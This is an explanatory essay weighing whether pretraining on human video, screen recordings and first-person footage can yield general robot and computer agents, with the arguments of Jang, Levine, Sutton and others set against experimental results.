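# Can internet video pretraining produce general agents, as text pretraining produced language models?

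## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

In video pretraining, a model learns from a very large collection of recordings, usually by predicting what comes next in them, before anyone trains it for a particular job. Language models got their general abilities from the same procedure with text. Several companies and research groups now expect that a model that predicts enough recorded human activity will similarly become a general agent. An agent here is a system that pursues a goal by choosing actions and responding to their results. A general agent can do this reasonably well with a goal it has never practised, in a place it has never seen, whether it controls a mouse and keyboard or a pair of robot arms.

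Jang (2026), a researcher at the chip maker NVIDIA, states the claim most fully in *World Models and the Data Problem in Robotics*. Jang imagines a model that learns from 100 million hours of video from cameras that people wear, about 150 human lifetimes, with the single objective of predicting the next hours from the hours before them. Jang calls this "next-token prediction for the physical world", after the word fragments, or tokens, that language models predict. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, from the small San Francisco company Standard Intelligence, makes the same argument about office work. It says that a general computer agent needs an internet-sized stock of video, just as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, needed an internet-sized stock of text.

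### Strong, weak and trivial forms

Video of a person at work usually doesn't record the actions themselves, such as the motor commands that turn a hand. McCarthy, Tan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* that it also lacks the forces and the body's sense of its own position. The versions of the claim differ in how much recorded action a developer has to add.

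The **strong form** of the claim is that video alone suffices. Almost no one defends this literally, so refuting it refutes very little of what people are building. An agent has to output keystrokes or joint movements, and a model trained only to predict images has never produced either. Jang calls raw video "necessary but not sufficient". Standard Intelligence comes closer to the strong form when it writes that its model can learn "unsupervised from the entirety of the internet", but its training recipe begins with 40,000 hours of screen recordings that contractors labelled with their actions.

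The **weak form** is that video supplies most of the competence and a small amount of action data connects it to a body or a keyboard. This is the version that companies are spending money on. Standard Intelligence, for example, has one labelled hour for every 275 hours in its full video collection. According to Wing VC's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, the robot company Rhoda AI pretrains on hundreds of millions of internet videos and then needs as little as 10 to 20 hours of data from a given robot. According to the paper notes *EgoScale* (2026), the EgoScale project used 20,854 hours of human video, then a bridging stage with about 50 more human hours and 4 robot hours, before further training on the target robot's tasks. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 is a borderline case. Yi Yuqin's article for the Chinese outlet Huxiu, *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (2026), gives its pretraining mix as about 403,000 hours of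 human first-person video, 10,000 hours of people demonstrating with a hand-held gripper, and 23,500 hours of remote-controlled robots. Robot and gripper data make up one hour in thirteen of that mix, and 23,500 hours is a lot of robot time by any older standard.

The ratio matters less than what the action data contains. If that data only teaches the model how the robot's arm moves, and the robot can then do tasks that aren't in the data, the skill came from elsewhere, and video is a likely source. If the data includes demonstrations of every task in the test, the result doesn't support the weak form of the claim, however much video the model was pretrained on. A proper test also needs a control model trained the same way but without the video.

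The **trivial form** is that video helps somewhat. This could be true even if general agents need millions of hours of robot practice. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a dataset of skilled work filmed from the worker's viewpoint, lists the established ways to use such footage: mix it with a small robot dataset, pretrain on it and fine-tune on robot data, or use it only to train the part of the model that processes images. Better image processing is useful but falls far short of learning how to act. McCarthy and colleagues hope for better generalisation and less need for robot data. They also hope that abilities will emerge that robot data alone could not have produced, but they label this speculative. Most published gains support only the trivial form unless further work shows that they support a stronger one.

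### The vocabulary, with a kettle

Picture a woman pouring hot water from a kettle into a mug while a camera on her forehead films her hands.

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training. In video pretraining, a model goes through millions of clips and predicts frames it has not yet seen. The clips contain the correct frames, so nobody has to label the data. To predict well, the model has to learn that water falls, that mugs fill, and that people stop pouring near the brim.

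A *policy* is the part of an agent that chooses its next action based on what it has observed. For a robot pouring from a kettle, the input might be an image of a nearly full mug and the output "turn the wrist back ten degrees". Researchers write a policy as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s.

*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest way to train a policy. A person steers the robot through the pour by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer logs the camera images and the arm's movements. The model predicts the next joint angles, and training adjusts it to shrink the difference between its prediction and what the operator did (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*). This works only where someone has logged the actions, and the woman with the forehead camera logged none.

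A *world model* predicts what the agent will observe next, often given a proposed action. This is written as p(s′ | s, a), where s′ is the next situation. Given the current image and the proposed action "tilt ten degrees further", it predicts a fuller mug or a spill. An agent can use it to predict the results of several tilts and then carry out the best one. A model that predicts the next frame of the woman's video without a proposed action is also a world model, but it is less useful for choosing actions because it predicts what she will do and can't take the robot's possible actions as input.

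An *inverse dynamics model* infers the action that happened between two images, p(a | s, s′). If a kettle is upright in the first image and leaning in the second, the model infers that the wrist holding it turned. For computer use, p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* takes ten consecutive screenshots, covering two seconds, and lists the key presses, clicks, cursor movements and scrolling that the images imply. In the weak form of the claim, a developer can train such a model on a modest set of recordings with logged actions, use it to label a huge set without them, and then do behaviour cloning on the inferred actions.

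When a video has no record of the actions taken in it, a model can learn its own codes for what changed between frames, such as code 17 whenever a held container tips. Such a code is called a *latent action*. *DreamDojo*, a robot world model pretrained on 44,000 hours of first-person video, represents latent actions as lists of numbers and uses them to label all its videos in the same way. Someone still has to find out which motor commands correspond to code 17 on a particular robot arm.

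Developers combine these parts in two main designs. A *vision-language-action model* starts from a model that already relates pictures to words, and learns to output actions. A *world-action model* predicts future frames and the robot's actions together, and usually starts from a video predictor. In November, NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2, a world-action model, in *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026).

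*Post-training* is later training that fits a pretrained model to its tasks through chosen demonstrations, feedback or practice. For example, a robot whose model was pretrained on video of a woman pouring from a kettle might practice with its own kettle, spill, and adjust. If the practice is scored and the model learns to raise the score, the method is called reinforcement learning. Some of this adjustment deals with the *embodiment gap*, the difference between the robot's body and the body in the video. The woman has five fingers and skin that feels the steam, while the robot may have two metal prongs and a camera at a different height.

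### What predicting text delivered, and what came later

GPT-3 provides the clearest standard because OpenAI first released it with almost no post-training. It had broad but often unreliable knowledge, on subjects from French grammar to tax law. People could steer it by writing the start of a document that would naturally continue with what they wanted, which was the original meaning of prompting. It could also learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters (the internal numbers set by training). OpenAI hadn't trained it specifically to add, but when shown a few solved sums, it got nearly all two-digit additions right and about a quarter of four-digit ones.

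The pretrained language model was a poor agent. When given a question, it might answer or write more questions, because the web has many lists of questions. On long tasks, its mistakes accumulated.

Post-training changed that in stages. In 2022 OpenAI created InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on written demonstrations and human ratings. Raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then produced models that reason at length and correct their own mistakes. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that applying this training directly to a pretrained model raised the model's score on an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. Software agents were trained similarly, in environments where a program can check whether the job is done. Agents that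 operate a computer through its screen were developed in the same way. Standard Intelligence describes the usual method as fine-tuning on annotated screenshots and then building a practice environment for each kind of task.

So it is fair to expect a pretrained video model to have what GPT-3 had at the same stage: broad knowledge of how activities go, some way to ask for a particular behaviour, and the ability to take up a new task from a demonstration. Failing to run a kitchen at that stage should not count against it, because GPT-3 could not have run a software project either. Post-training may then improve the model a great deal, provided that pretraining has given it some ability to build on. Reinforcement learning cannot reward a robot for getting water into the mug if the robot never does so. DeepSeek's model already solved about one problem in six before its reinforcement learning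 began.

### Three kinds of recording

People on both sides of this debate say "video" and mean quite different things.

*Web video* is video already on the internet, mostly filmed from a third-person viewpoint. There is an enormous amount of it, but most is irrelevant to training agents. Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Omdia that YouTube alone holds 280,000 years of footage. According to research covered by TechSpot, the typical YouTube video runs for 64 seconds, and 40% are music tracks with no voice-over. Only 38% showed signs of editing, so the common complaint that web video is all cuts and montage is exaggerated. Jang complains instead that demonstrations of handiwork appear "amid talking heads and landscapes".

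*Screen recordings* show a computer display while someone uses it: coding livestreams, film editing, video game playthroughs. Many are also on the web, but they deserve separate treatment because the user's actions, though not recorded, leave visible traces. If a K appears in a text box, the user almost certainly pressed K. Standard Intelligence has gathered 11 million hours of screen recordings and trained on some of them. It says the largest open dataset of computer use with recorded actions has under 20 hours of full-speed video, so outsiders can check very little of this work on comparable data.

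*First-person video* comes from a camera worn by the person acting, and people now record it mostly for training. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, value it because it shows hands and objects up close and in the order the work happens. An industry has grown around it in about a year. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a woman who wore a GoPro while packing aprons in a textile factory in Karur, India, and who first learned from the reporter what the footage was for. Yi Yuqin (2026) reports in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* that the robot maker Figure pays the public for clips of housework and had received 37.5 million by October.

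Some of these collections include more than video. NVIDIA's Human-1M, for example, comes with continuous tracking of the head and hands (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). Hand tracking supplies part of the information in an action label, so success with such data is weaker evidence that agents can learn from plain footage. Other collections fall into more than one category. Deng and Zhou (2026), in *HumanNet*, assembled a million hours by combining web videos with their own recordings, some first-person and some filmed from outside.

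| Material | Size | As of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that GPT-3 trained on | about 300 billion tokens | 2020 | Potter |
| Text in the largest current models | tens of trillions of tokens | October 2026 | Potter |
| All usable public text (Epoch AI's estimate) | about 300 trillion tokens | 2024 | Potter |
| Web video: YouTube | about 2.5 billion hours | end of 2025 | Cyprus Mail |
| Screen recordings: largest company collection here | 11 million hours | undated | Standard Intelligence |
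| Mixed web and purpose-made human video: HumanNet | 1 million hours | May 2026 | Deng and Zhou |
| First-person video: Human-1M | 1 million hours, of which 100,000 open | November 2026 | O’Shei |
| First-person video: Egocentric-100K, open | 100,405 hours | undated | *Egocentric-100K* |
| First-person video: Ego4D, an older research standard | about 3,670 hours | listed May 2026 | Deng and Zhou |
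| Teleoperated robot data in GR00T 2 | 23,500 hours | November 2026 | Yi |

Tokens can't be converted exactly into hours, but reading aloud gives a rough comparison. At 150 words a minute, a person reads about 12,000 tokens an hour, so GPT-3's training text would take about 25 million hours to read, and the text behind today's largest models would take a couple of billion. By this measure, YouTube is as big as a modern text corpus, the screen recordings are nearly half the size of GPT-3's training text, and Human-1M is a twenty-fifth the size of GPT-3's training text. Converting video into tokens instead gives a count that depends on the compression method. Standard Intelligence's own method turns 11 million hours into roughly 6.6 trillion tokens, while the older methods it compares itself to produce about a hundred times as many from the same human activity.

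So the footage closest to what a robot needs is the scarcest, but the supply is growing fast. Yi reports that in April 2026 the Chinese retailer JD.com announced it would collect 10 million hours of people's real-world activity within two years, with up to 600,000 people taking part. That would still be only a tenth of the amount Jang has in mind.

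## The case that watching people at scale will produce general agents

Jang's February 2026 essay gives a personal opinion, not NVIDIA's. Jang argues, roughly, that AI systems have become capable by learning from enormous amounts of data, but robots have very little data, and what they have is narrow. Jang sees people as producing the right sort of experience all day, everywhere, and so proposes recording them, training a model to predict the recordings, and connecting that model to a robot. Many others who make this case work for companies that would profit if it is right, and NVIDIA sells the chips that such training needs.

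### Where the data would come from

Jang writes that every major breakthrough in AI "comes down to one thing: data". Besides GPT-3, the essay cites image generators, which learned from billions of pictures. Observers who aren't selling robots agree, at least about language. Potter cites the research group Epoch AI's finding that training sets for language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the roboticist Vedder explains that more text kept helping because almost every newly collected web page contained something new, even if only a new kind of typo, so a model couldn't rely on memorising.

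Robots have no such supply, since most robot data comes from teleoperation, and each hour of it takes a robot, an operator and a room. NVIDIA's robotics director, Jim Fan, says in Humanoid Guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes* that one robot can't collect more than 24 hours of data a day, and in practice collects about three. Potter adds that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and that only a fraction of what they record is useful.

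The narrowness bothers Jang more than the cost. Text and photographs came from people going about their lives, so they include odd cases that nobody would have thought to collect, while a robotics lab gets only the cases it sets up. "You can't teleoperate your way to the long tail," Jang writes, meaning the vast number of situations that are each rare. Jagdeep Singh, who runs the robot company Rhoda AI, sees the same weakness in simulation. He argues in TBPN Digest's *Rhoda AI emerges from stealth with $450M Series A* (2026) that deliberately generated data misses the strange cases that turn up in a real warehouse, however good the simulated physics is.

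Jang's solution is to record people, whom he calls "robots that have already been deployed at scale". Eight billion people, each awake for about 16 hours a day, together live through Jang's 100 million hours in a little over a minute. The figure of 150 lifetimes comes from dividing those hours by a 76-year life of 24-hour days. Counting only the 16 waking hours, since footage of people sleeping isn't useful, gives about 225 lifetimes. Jang thinks the supply is barely touched because both figures are tiny next to the number of people whose writing went into language models. But the number of people and places matters more than the number of lifetimes, because ten hours each from ten million people would cover far more situations than the complete lives of 225.

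Jang objects that people make robot data on demand, but they also make most of today's first-person video on demand. The textile worker in Karur was at least doing real work, which is an advantage over a lab, but a company that pays for clips of housework will get only the activity it requested. Jang hopes that smart glasses will eventually make first-person video a by-product of ordinary life, but concedes that "we're not there yet" and that adding sensors makes this harder, because someone wearing an elaborate rig is again a paid demonstrator with special equipment.

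### What it would take to predict the next few hours

Jang's claim is that no model could predict hours of video well without understanding what it sees.

To predict the next half second of the video of the woman with the kettle, a model has to work out how the water will fall. To predict the next ten seconds, it needs some grasp of what roboticists call affordances, the uses an object offers, such as a handle for holding or a mug for filling. To predict the next hour, it has to infer her plan, which is to make tea for visitors, fetch the milk and wash up after they leave. Jang describes this combination of remembering, understanding and predicting as "what we call thinking".

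Models cannot yet predict video as far ahead as this argument requires. By Jang's own account, they can now predict a few seconds. Hours are harder, though Jang sees a path to them through longer memory and better architectures, and coherence over days or weeks is "an open research question". Current models therefore train on short-range prediction, which calls for physics. Training on the long-range prediction that would force them to learn plans has hardly begun.

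Jang also argues that a model should generate video, even though a robot needs only motor commands, because people can watch the video and check whether the model knows how to do the task: "The pixels are the proof". This is the weakest step in the essay, because a convincing video shows that a model knows what pouring looks like, but the water could still be flowing at the wrong rate for a robot that has to stop before the brim. Some researchers instead train models to predict a compressed description of the coming scene, which can leave out details such as individual blades of grass.

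Jang accepts that a world model without actions is "just a physics simulator you can observe but not steer", and proposes using words in place of the missing motor commands. Captions would divide all 100 million hours of video into short steps such as "reaching for the cup", "grasping the handle" and "pouring". The model would learn from them how the world tends to change when a person intends a particular action, and a user could later command the robot in the same words.

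Captions work for any video and any body, but they are coarse. For example, the word "pouring" doesn't help a robot choose between two wrist angles, because it covers both. Latent actions, which *DreamDojo* uses for the same purpose, can capture finer differences, but users can't give commands in them.

### Giving the model a body

The next step is to transfer what the model learned from human bodies to a robot's body. Jang's evidence is DreamZero, a world-action model from Jang's group, which attempted tasks that no robot in its training data had performed, such as untying shoelaces. Jang calls this the "AI Slop" phase because the robot makes roughly the right movement but doesn't do the job accurately or reliably. Jang blames this partly on the third-person viewpoint of most web video, which footage from a head or wrist camera would correct.

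Even with a perfect viewpoint, a robot's body differs from a person's. Jang gives the example of picking up a credit card lying flat on a table. A person slides a fingertip under the card's edge and pinches it, but a robot with a two-pronged gripper has to push the card to the edge of the table and clamp it from the side. Human video contains many examples of the first method, but a model needs robot data to learn the second. Jang concludes that a humanoid is the best robot for this plan and could start work after a few hours of play data (recordings of the robot moving around without a set task).

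Jang concedes a point that weakens that conclusion. Predicted video has to be converted into motor commands, and Jang expects the robot data needed for this to grow with the number of joints. A dexterous hand can have dozens of motors. A more human hand therefore makes the video more relevant but the conversion harder to learn, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Jang says "we don't yet know" how much robot play it would take.

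Video does not record touch. Jang hypothesizes that a model that has learned from plentiful video will need only a little touch data, just as DreamZero needed relatively little action data, but says this "remains to be demonstrated".

Physical Intelligence found that human video helped its robots more as their pretraining became more diverse, which is some evidence for transfer from people to robots. The company develops vision-language-action models, which map observations directly to actions, an approach Jang considers "a dead end". If human video helps these models too, the argument for recording people can hold even if the argument for predicting pixels fails.

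### Waves on a beach

According to Singh, Rhoda pretrains partly on web video that has nothing to do with handling objects, such as clips of waves on a beach. The theory is that a model picks up general physics from all the clips. Singh compares this to ChatGPT, which wasn't trained only on Shakespeare.

Singh's co-founder Andrew Wooten told Koetsier in *Rhoda AI* that children can catch an apple long before they learn about gravity, because they have seen enough things fall. He thinks a vision-language-action model never gets that intuition. Its pretraining lets it recognise a bottle, but its ability to pick the bottle up comes entirely from robot data. Yilun Du, a Harvard computer scientist who also trains robot models on video, makes a similar point in the Kempner Institute's *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination*: "Language contains little direct information about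 how the physical world behaves".

The Shakespeare comparison fails for footage in which nobody is doing anything. Every page in a language model's training data is an example of someone writing, which is what the model will do, but a video of waves has no example of anyone acting. Such footage may still help a model learn physics, but it can't contribute to skill in the way that even a bad novel contributes to a language model's prose. Jang treats landscapes as noise that uses up a model's capacity. Rhoda's model needed little robot data, but it trained on both the beaches and the people at work, so the result doesn't show which footage helped.

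Rhoda has raised $450 million to train robots from video, from backers including Khosla Ventures and Temasek, according to The Robot Report's *Rhoda AI exits stealth with $450M to train robots from video* (2026). Runway, which also has a product to promote, argues that web video can replace expensive robot data in pretraining, as O'Shei (2026) reports in *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics*.

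### The same argument for computers

OpenAI made an early form of the computer argument in 2022. The internet has many videos of people building houses in the game Minecraft and making presentations, and a model could learn from them as GPT learned from text, but the videos don't record which keys the person pressed.

Standard Intelligence builds on this and criticizes agents made from language models. It says that these agents can't act on more than a few seconds of context or follow video at full speed, and that the labelled screenshots they learn from are expensive, while millions of hours of screen recordings are already online. It therefore claims that a general computer agent "requires an internet-scale video corpus". A computer agent has one clear advantage over a robot here, because its outputs are the same key presses and mouse movements that the person in the recording used.

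Standard Intelligence, a team of six, reports in *A Brief Fundraising Update* that it has raised $75 million, less than Rhoda but a lot for a team that size. It expects video pretraining to produce superhuman performance on general computer tasks. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, calls this "the only approach that can truly scale action data" in *Standard Intelligence*. But the company doesn't expect watching to be enough for its larger goal of transformative AI. It says in the update that such AI will have to explore new environments and build skills there, which it describes as a substantial shift from how companies train models now.

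The claim that a general computer agent "requires" an enormous stock of screen recordings now looks doubtful. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that works across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs. OpenAI's launch materials call it "the world’s best computer use model" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes a car transmission that Astra modelled in a computer-aided design program, one of the jobs Standard Intelligence had in mind for its own model. Unless OpenAI trained Astra on such a stock of recordings, a general computer agent doesn't require one. Video could still turn out to be cheaper, or better for continuous movements such as dragging and drawing.

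### Which premises are open to a test

Some of these premises are ordinary empirical claims, but others are comparisons with language models, and we can fully test those only by doing the training and checking the results.

| Premise | Kind | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data is too scarce and narrow to produce a general robot | Empirical | A robot becomes broadly reliable after training on teleoperation or simulation alone |
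| More human video keeps adding skill | Empirical | Scores stop rising beyond a few million hours, even with larger models |
| Skill carries over from human bodies to robots | Empirical | On tasks missing from the robot data, a model does equally well without the human video |
| Unrelated footage helps with physics | Empirical | Removing it from pretraining costs the robot nothing |
| A computer agent needs a huge video corpus | Empirical | One general computer agent exists that never had such a corpus |
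| Accurate video prediction requires understanding | Empirical, but borrowed from text | A model predicts long videos well and still can't tell which of several actions would work |
| Video will make touch data go further, as it did for action data | Analogy | Robots need as much touch data with video pretraining as without it |
| Video will do for agents what text did for language models | Analogy | A model trained on 100 million hours makes fine videos but can't take up a new task from a demonstration |

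The second row has the most direct evidence so far. Dyna Robotics pretrained models on different amounts of first-person video, then trained them further on robot data. On 14 tasks, the models scored 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with 1 million, according to Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*. Scores were still rising at 1 million hours, but the last tenfold increase in video added 8 percentage points, down from 17 for the one before, and Jang's plan calls for another hundredfold increase.

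People rely most on the last row. Fan's timeline of language-model milestones, the "Great Parallel", puts robotics at its GPT-2 moment, one model before GPT-3. Vincent Sitzmann of MIT also expects embodied AI to have a moment like the one language models had. In MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, he describes it as a "decades-out goal" in which a pretrained AI explores with an unfamiliar robot until it has worked out how the robot's body moves. Fan and Sitzmann make the same comparison but disagree widely about how much will come of it and how soon.

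In the subtitle, Jang calls human experience "the only scalable path" to general physical AI, a stronger claim than any in the table. Astra is the most interesting challenge to that claim. When people connected it to robot arms, it put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). In a later comparison in Huxiu's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), Astra succeeded 66.3% of the time when controlling robots directly, ahead of models built for the purpose, though it remains slow, costly and imprecise.

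Astra's implications for Jang's argument depend on its training data, and accounts of that data conflict. The September article says it had no special robot training. Vedder says OpenAI pretrained it on first-person human video and teleoperation data. If Vedder is right, Astra is evidence for the value of human video, at least when mixed with robot data and a great deal of text. If the article is right, a model can learn to control robots fairly well through an approach that Jang's essay leaves out.

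## The case that watching is not enough

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor who co-founded Physical Intelligence, has argued at length against starting from video, but he is optimistic about robots. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Patel, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, that five years was a good median guess for when a robot could run a household on its own. He expects developers to get there by collecting robot data, which is also his company's business.

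### Text as a shortcut

Levine's June 2025 essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* challenges the hope that a model could learn about the world from video much as people learn from experience. The success of language models encouraged this hope. Predicting the next word is a simple procedure that produces something that resembles thought, and scientists tend to trust simple theories that explain a lot, such as Hooke's law for springs. By this reasoning, the brain might learn by a similarly simple procedure.

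Levine suggests a less exciting explanation, that a language model can copy the results of human thinking without learning how to do it. Before typing "the mug is nearly full", a person has looked at a mug, picked out the one fact about it that mattered and put it into words. The model only has to predict the sentence. Levine calls this "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". The model is like the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows on a wall, because it has access only to internet text and not to the human thought that produced it.

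Video records whatever is in view, so a video model has to learn which parts matter. Levine thought this was why video prediction had not produced results like those of text prediction. He gave Patel the example of a camera pointing out of a window at clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. A model could improve its predictions by learning how people behave in crowds, but it could also improve them by learning about ice particles in the clouds, which someone could study for decades without getting to the pedestrians.

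This is a problem for Jang's claim that predicting hours of video requires understanding. The claim may hold for a perfect predictor, but a real model has limited capacity and can keep improving for a long time at predicting details that don't matter. In the video of the woman with the kettle, a curtain moving behind her may fill more pixels than the water line in the mug.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, ran into the same difficulty. In a 2026 conversation with Manyika, he says he believed that "if we can do video, we can do everything", but that learning from video turned out to be much harder than learning from text. His remedy, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, is to predict a compressed description of the scene instead of its pixels. Levine would rather give the model a task to guide what it learns from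 video. If you spent a year watching recordings of every sport and only then learned that you had to play tennis, you would have wasted most of the year because you hadn't known what to look for.

The shortcut argument removes a reason for believing the weak form of the claim, that video can supply most of an agent's competence, but it doesn't deny that claim. It means only that the success of text no longer shows that video will succeed too. The argument fully applies to Rhoda's waves but applies less well to the woman's video, which contains traces of her thinking. Her plan determines where her hand goes next, though a sentence would state the plan outright. Levine's remark about poor results also dates from mid-2025, before DreamZero attempted tasks that were missing from its robot data.

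### Why a better model might learn less from people

Levine's other 2025 essay, *Sporks of AGI*, is specifically about robots. A spork combines a spoon and a fork but is not very good as either. Levine uses it as a metaphor for the substitutes that researchers use to avoid collecting robot data: simulators, handheld grippers, and video of people. He calls the resulting data surrogate data.

Suppose a developer trains one model on video of the woman pouring and on recordings of a two-pronged robot. Her video helps the robot only if the model treats the two situations as alike, so that what it learns from her hand changes how it moves the prongs. A weak model may not distinguish them, but a stronger one easily tells skin from metal and can fit the data by learning separate behaviors for hands and prongs. On this argument, the overlap between human video and robot data shrinks as models improve,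 so the video becomes less useful just when developers can train on more of it.

Developers can hide the difference between human and robot hands from the model. Physical Intelligence lists methods such as masking out parts of the image or using a generative model to turn human hands into robot hands. Levine compares hiding the difference to lobotomising the model. Sometimes the difference matters. For example, a fingertip can slide under a credit card, but a gripper can't.

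One reader commented under Levine's essay that this was close to a tautology, since the best training data is obviously the real thing, and asked how much of it a robot needs. The reader compared surrogate data to the drills in which tennis players build most of their skill before they move on to strong opponents. Levine replied that many readers had called the essay obvious, about half of them meaning obviously right and the other half obviously wrong. That doesn't settle how much real data a robot needs, and he told Patel that nobody knows. Another reader pointed out that a dexterous robot hand is more like a human hand than like a gripper, so for a humanoid, human video might be better training data than data from robots with grippers.

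Levine has since co-written a paper whose main result seems to contradict the shrinking overlap. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues pretrained several copies of a model, each on more varied robot data than the last. The first had no robot data, later ones had up to the company's full range of scenes and tasks, and the last also had data from other kinds of robots. They then fine-tuned each copy with and without human video, and tested it on things that only the human video showed. For instance, the robot data included putting eggs into cartons, but only the human video showed eggs being sorted by colour.

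With the full robot pretraining, 14 hours of human video across four tasks made a large difference:

| Task | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in an unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing new objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

With little or no robot pretraining, the human video didn't help. Kareer and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations of human and robot examples were far apart after little robot pretraining, as Levine's argument would suggest, but largely overlapped after the most varied pretraining.

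So better training increased the overlap. But the experiment varied the robot data and not the size of the model, so a much larger model might still learn to represent people and robots separately. The human data was also very different from typical YouTube video. The demonstrators wore cameras, repeated each task, and kept their hands in view so that software could track them in 3D and turn their movements into action labels.

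If the surrogate argument is right, it rules out both the weak and strong forms, because video can't supply most of the competence if strong models keep what they learn from video separate from what the robot does. It now looks doubtful that the overlap shrinks. But the paper doesn't show that the weak form is true, because its robots learned their basic skills from robot data and only the new variation from human data.

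### Robot data first

In 2026 Levine has mostly argued that training should start with robot data and add internet video afterward. He told the podcaster Peterman, in *Sergey Levine*, that the success of language models tempts people to start with YouTube and put robot data on top, but "it's actually the other way around". When you watch a cook pick up a salt shaker, you can remember the step as "add salt" without working out the cook's muscle movements, because you have salted food yourself. A model that has never controlled a body has no comparable experience to connect the video to. Levine cites the results of Kareer and colleagues as evidence.

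These results show that robot experience helps a model use human video. They don't show that training on human video first fails, since none of the models compared began with a huge amount of it. Dyna Robotics did train on human video first, and its scores kept rising as it added more.

Levine also rejects the premise that robot data is too scarce. In May he told Heater (2026), in *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, that collecting it is no harder than building a house or a bridge, and that researchers avoid it partly because they don't enjoy the work. Once a million robots are working, he says, the problem will be deciding how much of their data to throw away. This would answer Jang's complaint that nobody can capture the rare cases through teleoperation, because robots would encounter those cases as they work.

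The million robots don't exist yet, and Levine describes his company's deployments as experiments. One robot assembled boxes at a chocolate factory across the street from the company's office. Another made espresso for 13 hours, but according to Peterman's interview, a person gave it a new instruction about every five minutes, including when to clean up the coffee grounds it had spilled.

One of the experiments Levine described to Peterman even gives some support to Jang's side. His team wanted a UR5 robot arm to fold a T-shirt but had no recordings of that arm doing so. The model first generated an image of what the next stage should look like, then worked out the movement from the image, and the arm folded the shirt. Jang proposes the same two steps, but in this experiment the skill transferred from another robot rather than from a person.

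Levine still denies the weak form, because he wants robot data to supply the foundation, but he accepts more than the trivial form. He told Heater that there is nothing wrong with video or simulation, and that they will go a lot further on top of a model that already has plenty of real-world experience.

### Can anyone finish a robot before it starts work?

Levine also wants robots to keep improving on the job, the subject of his 2026 conference talk *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*. Improving on the job is the main point of *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained* (jimchris, 2026), the text of a May talk in Edmonton. The speaker agrees that pretraining helps but doubts that any fixed body of data, from people or from robots, can prepare a machine for the open world.

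A language model always receives and produces tokens, whatever the topic. For a robot, a slippery handle, a worn tool, different lighting or a person walking through can turn a familiar task into a new control problem. The talk connects this to Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's Big World Hypothesis, which holds that for many problems the world is far larger than the agent, so the agent can't observe or store all of it, or compute the best action for every situation. If so, data collection shouldn't aim to cover everything.

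People usually propose filling the gaps with reinforcement learning after pretraining. The speaker grants that this helps with a known task in a controlled setting, but doubts that it can help everywhere. Someone has to define success for each task, failed attempts break things, and training for one situation can damage skills the robot needs in another. The business also doesn't scale if every customer needs a team of engineers to collect data and retrain the model.

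What the speaker wants to scale is useful experience, which isn't the same as hours of operation. Ten thousand easy successes may teach a robot very little, while one failure, a correction and a recovery may teach it a lot. The talk proposes a test in which conditions keep changing and nobody tells the robot when. At each moment, an evaluator compares the robot's policy π_t with available substitutes, such as a specialist model or a human correction. For a substitute d, the robot's loss is

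J_H(d(π_t); h_t) − J_H(π_t; h_t),

where J_H is the reward earned over the next H steps and h_t is the history so far. A robot that learns from experience should lose less and less compared with the best substitute, even when the changes are new to it. The speaker knows of no existing benchmark that works this way, so the central claim remains untested.

The speaker argues only against the strong claim that general capability can be "fully specified offline, once and for all", which almost nobody building these systems believes. Video could still provide most of the knowledge a robot has when it is first deployed. The speaker also gives too little weight to a model's ability to adapt without retraining. A robot model with a long enough memory might adjust to a slippery handle from a few examples, as GPT-3 did with addition.

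### No goal and no feedback

Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, raised a more basic objection in a September 2025 podcast interview. He argued that language models imitate people and have no goal of their own. Without a goal, no action is right or wrong, so a model can't find out from the world whether it did well. Sutton doesn't count next-token prediction as a goal because it changes nothing outside the model.

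Behaviour cloning shows what he means. For each recorded situation s, training reduces −log π(a | s), which makes the demonstrator's action, a, more probable. That expression doesn't include what happened after the action. If the demonstrator spilled the tea, a perfect copy spills it too, which training counts as a success.

Part of the objection applies less to video than to text. Sutton complains that language models learn what a person would say rather than what would happen. A video model has to predict what did happen, such as where spilled tea went. But it still gets no feedback on its own actions. Whether it can work out their effects from other people's actions is a separate causal question.

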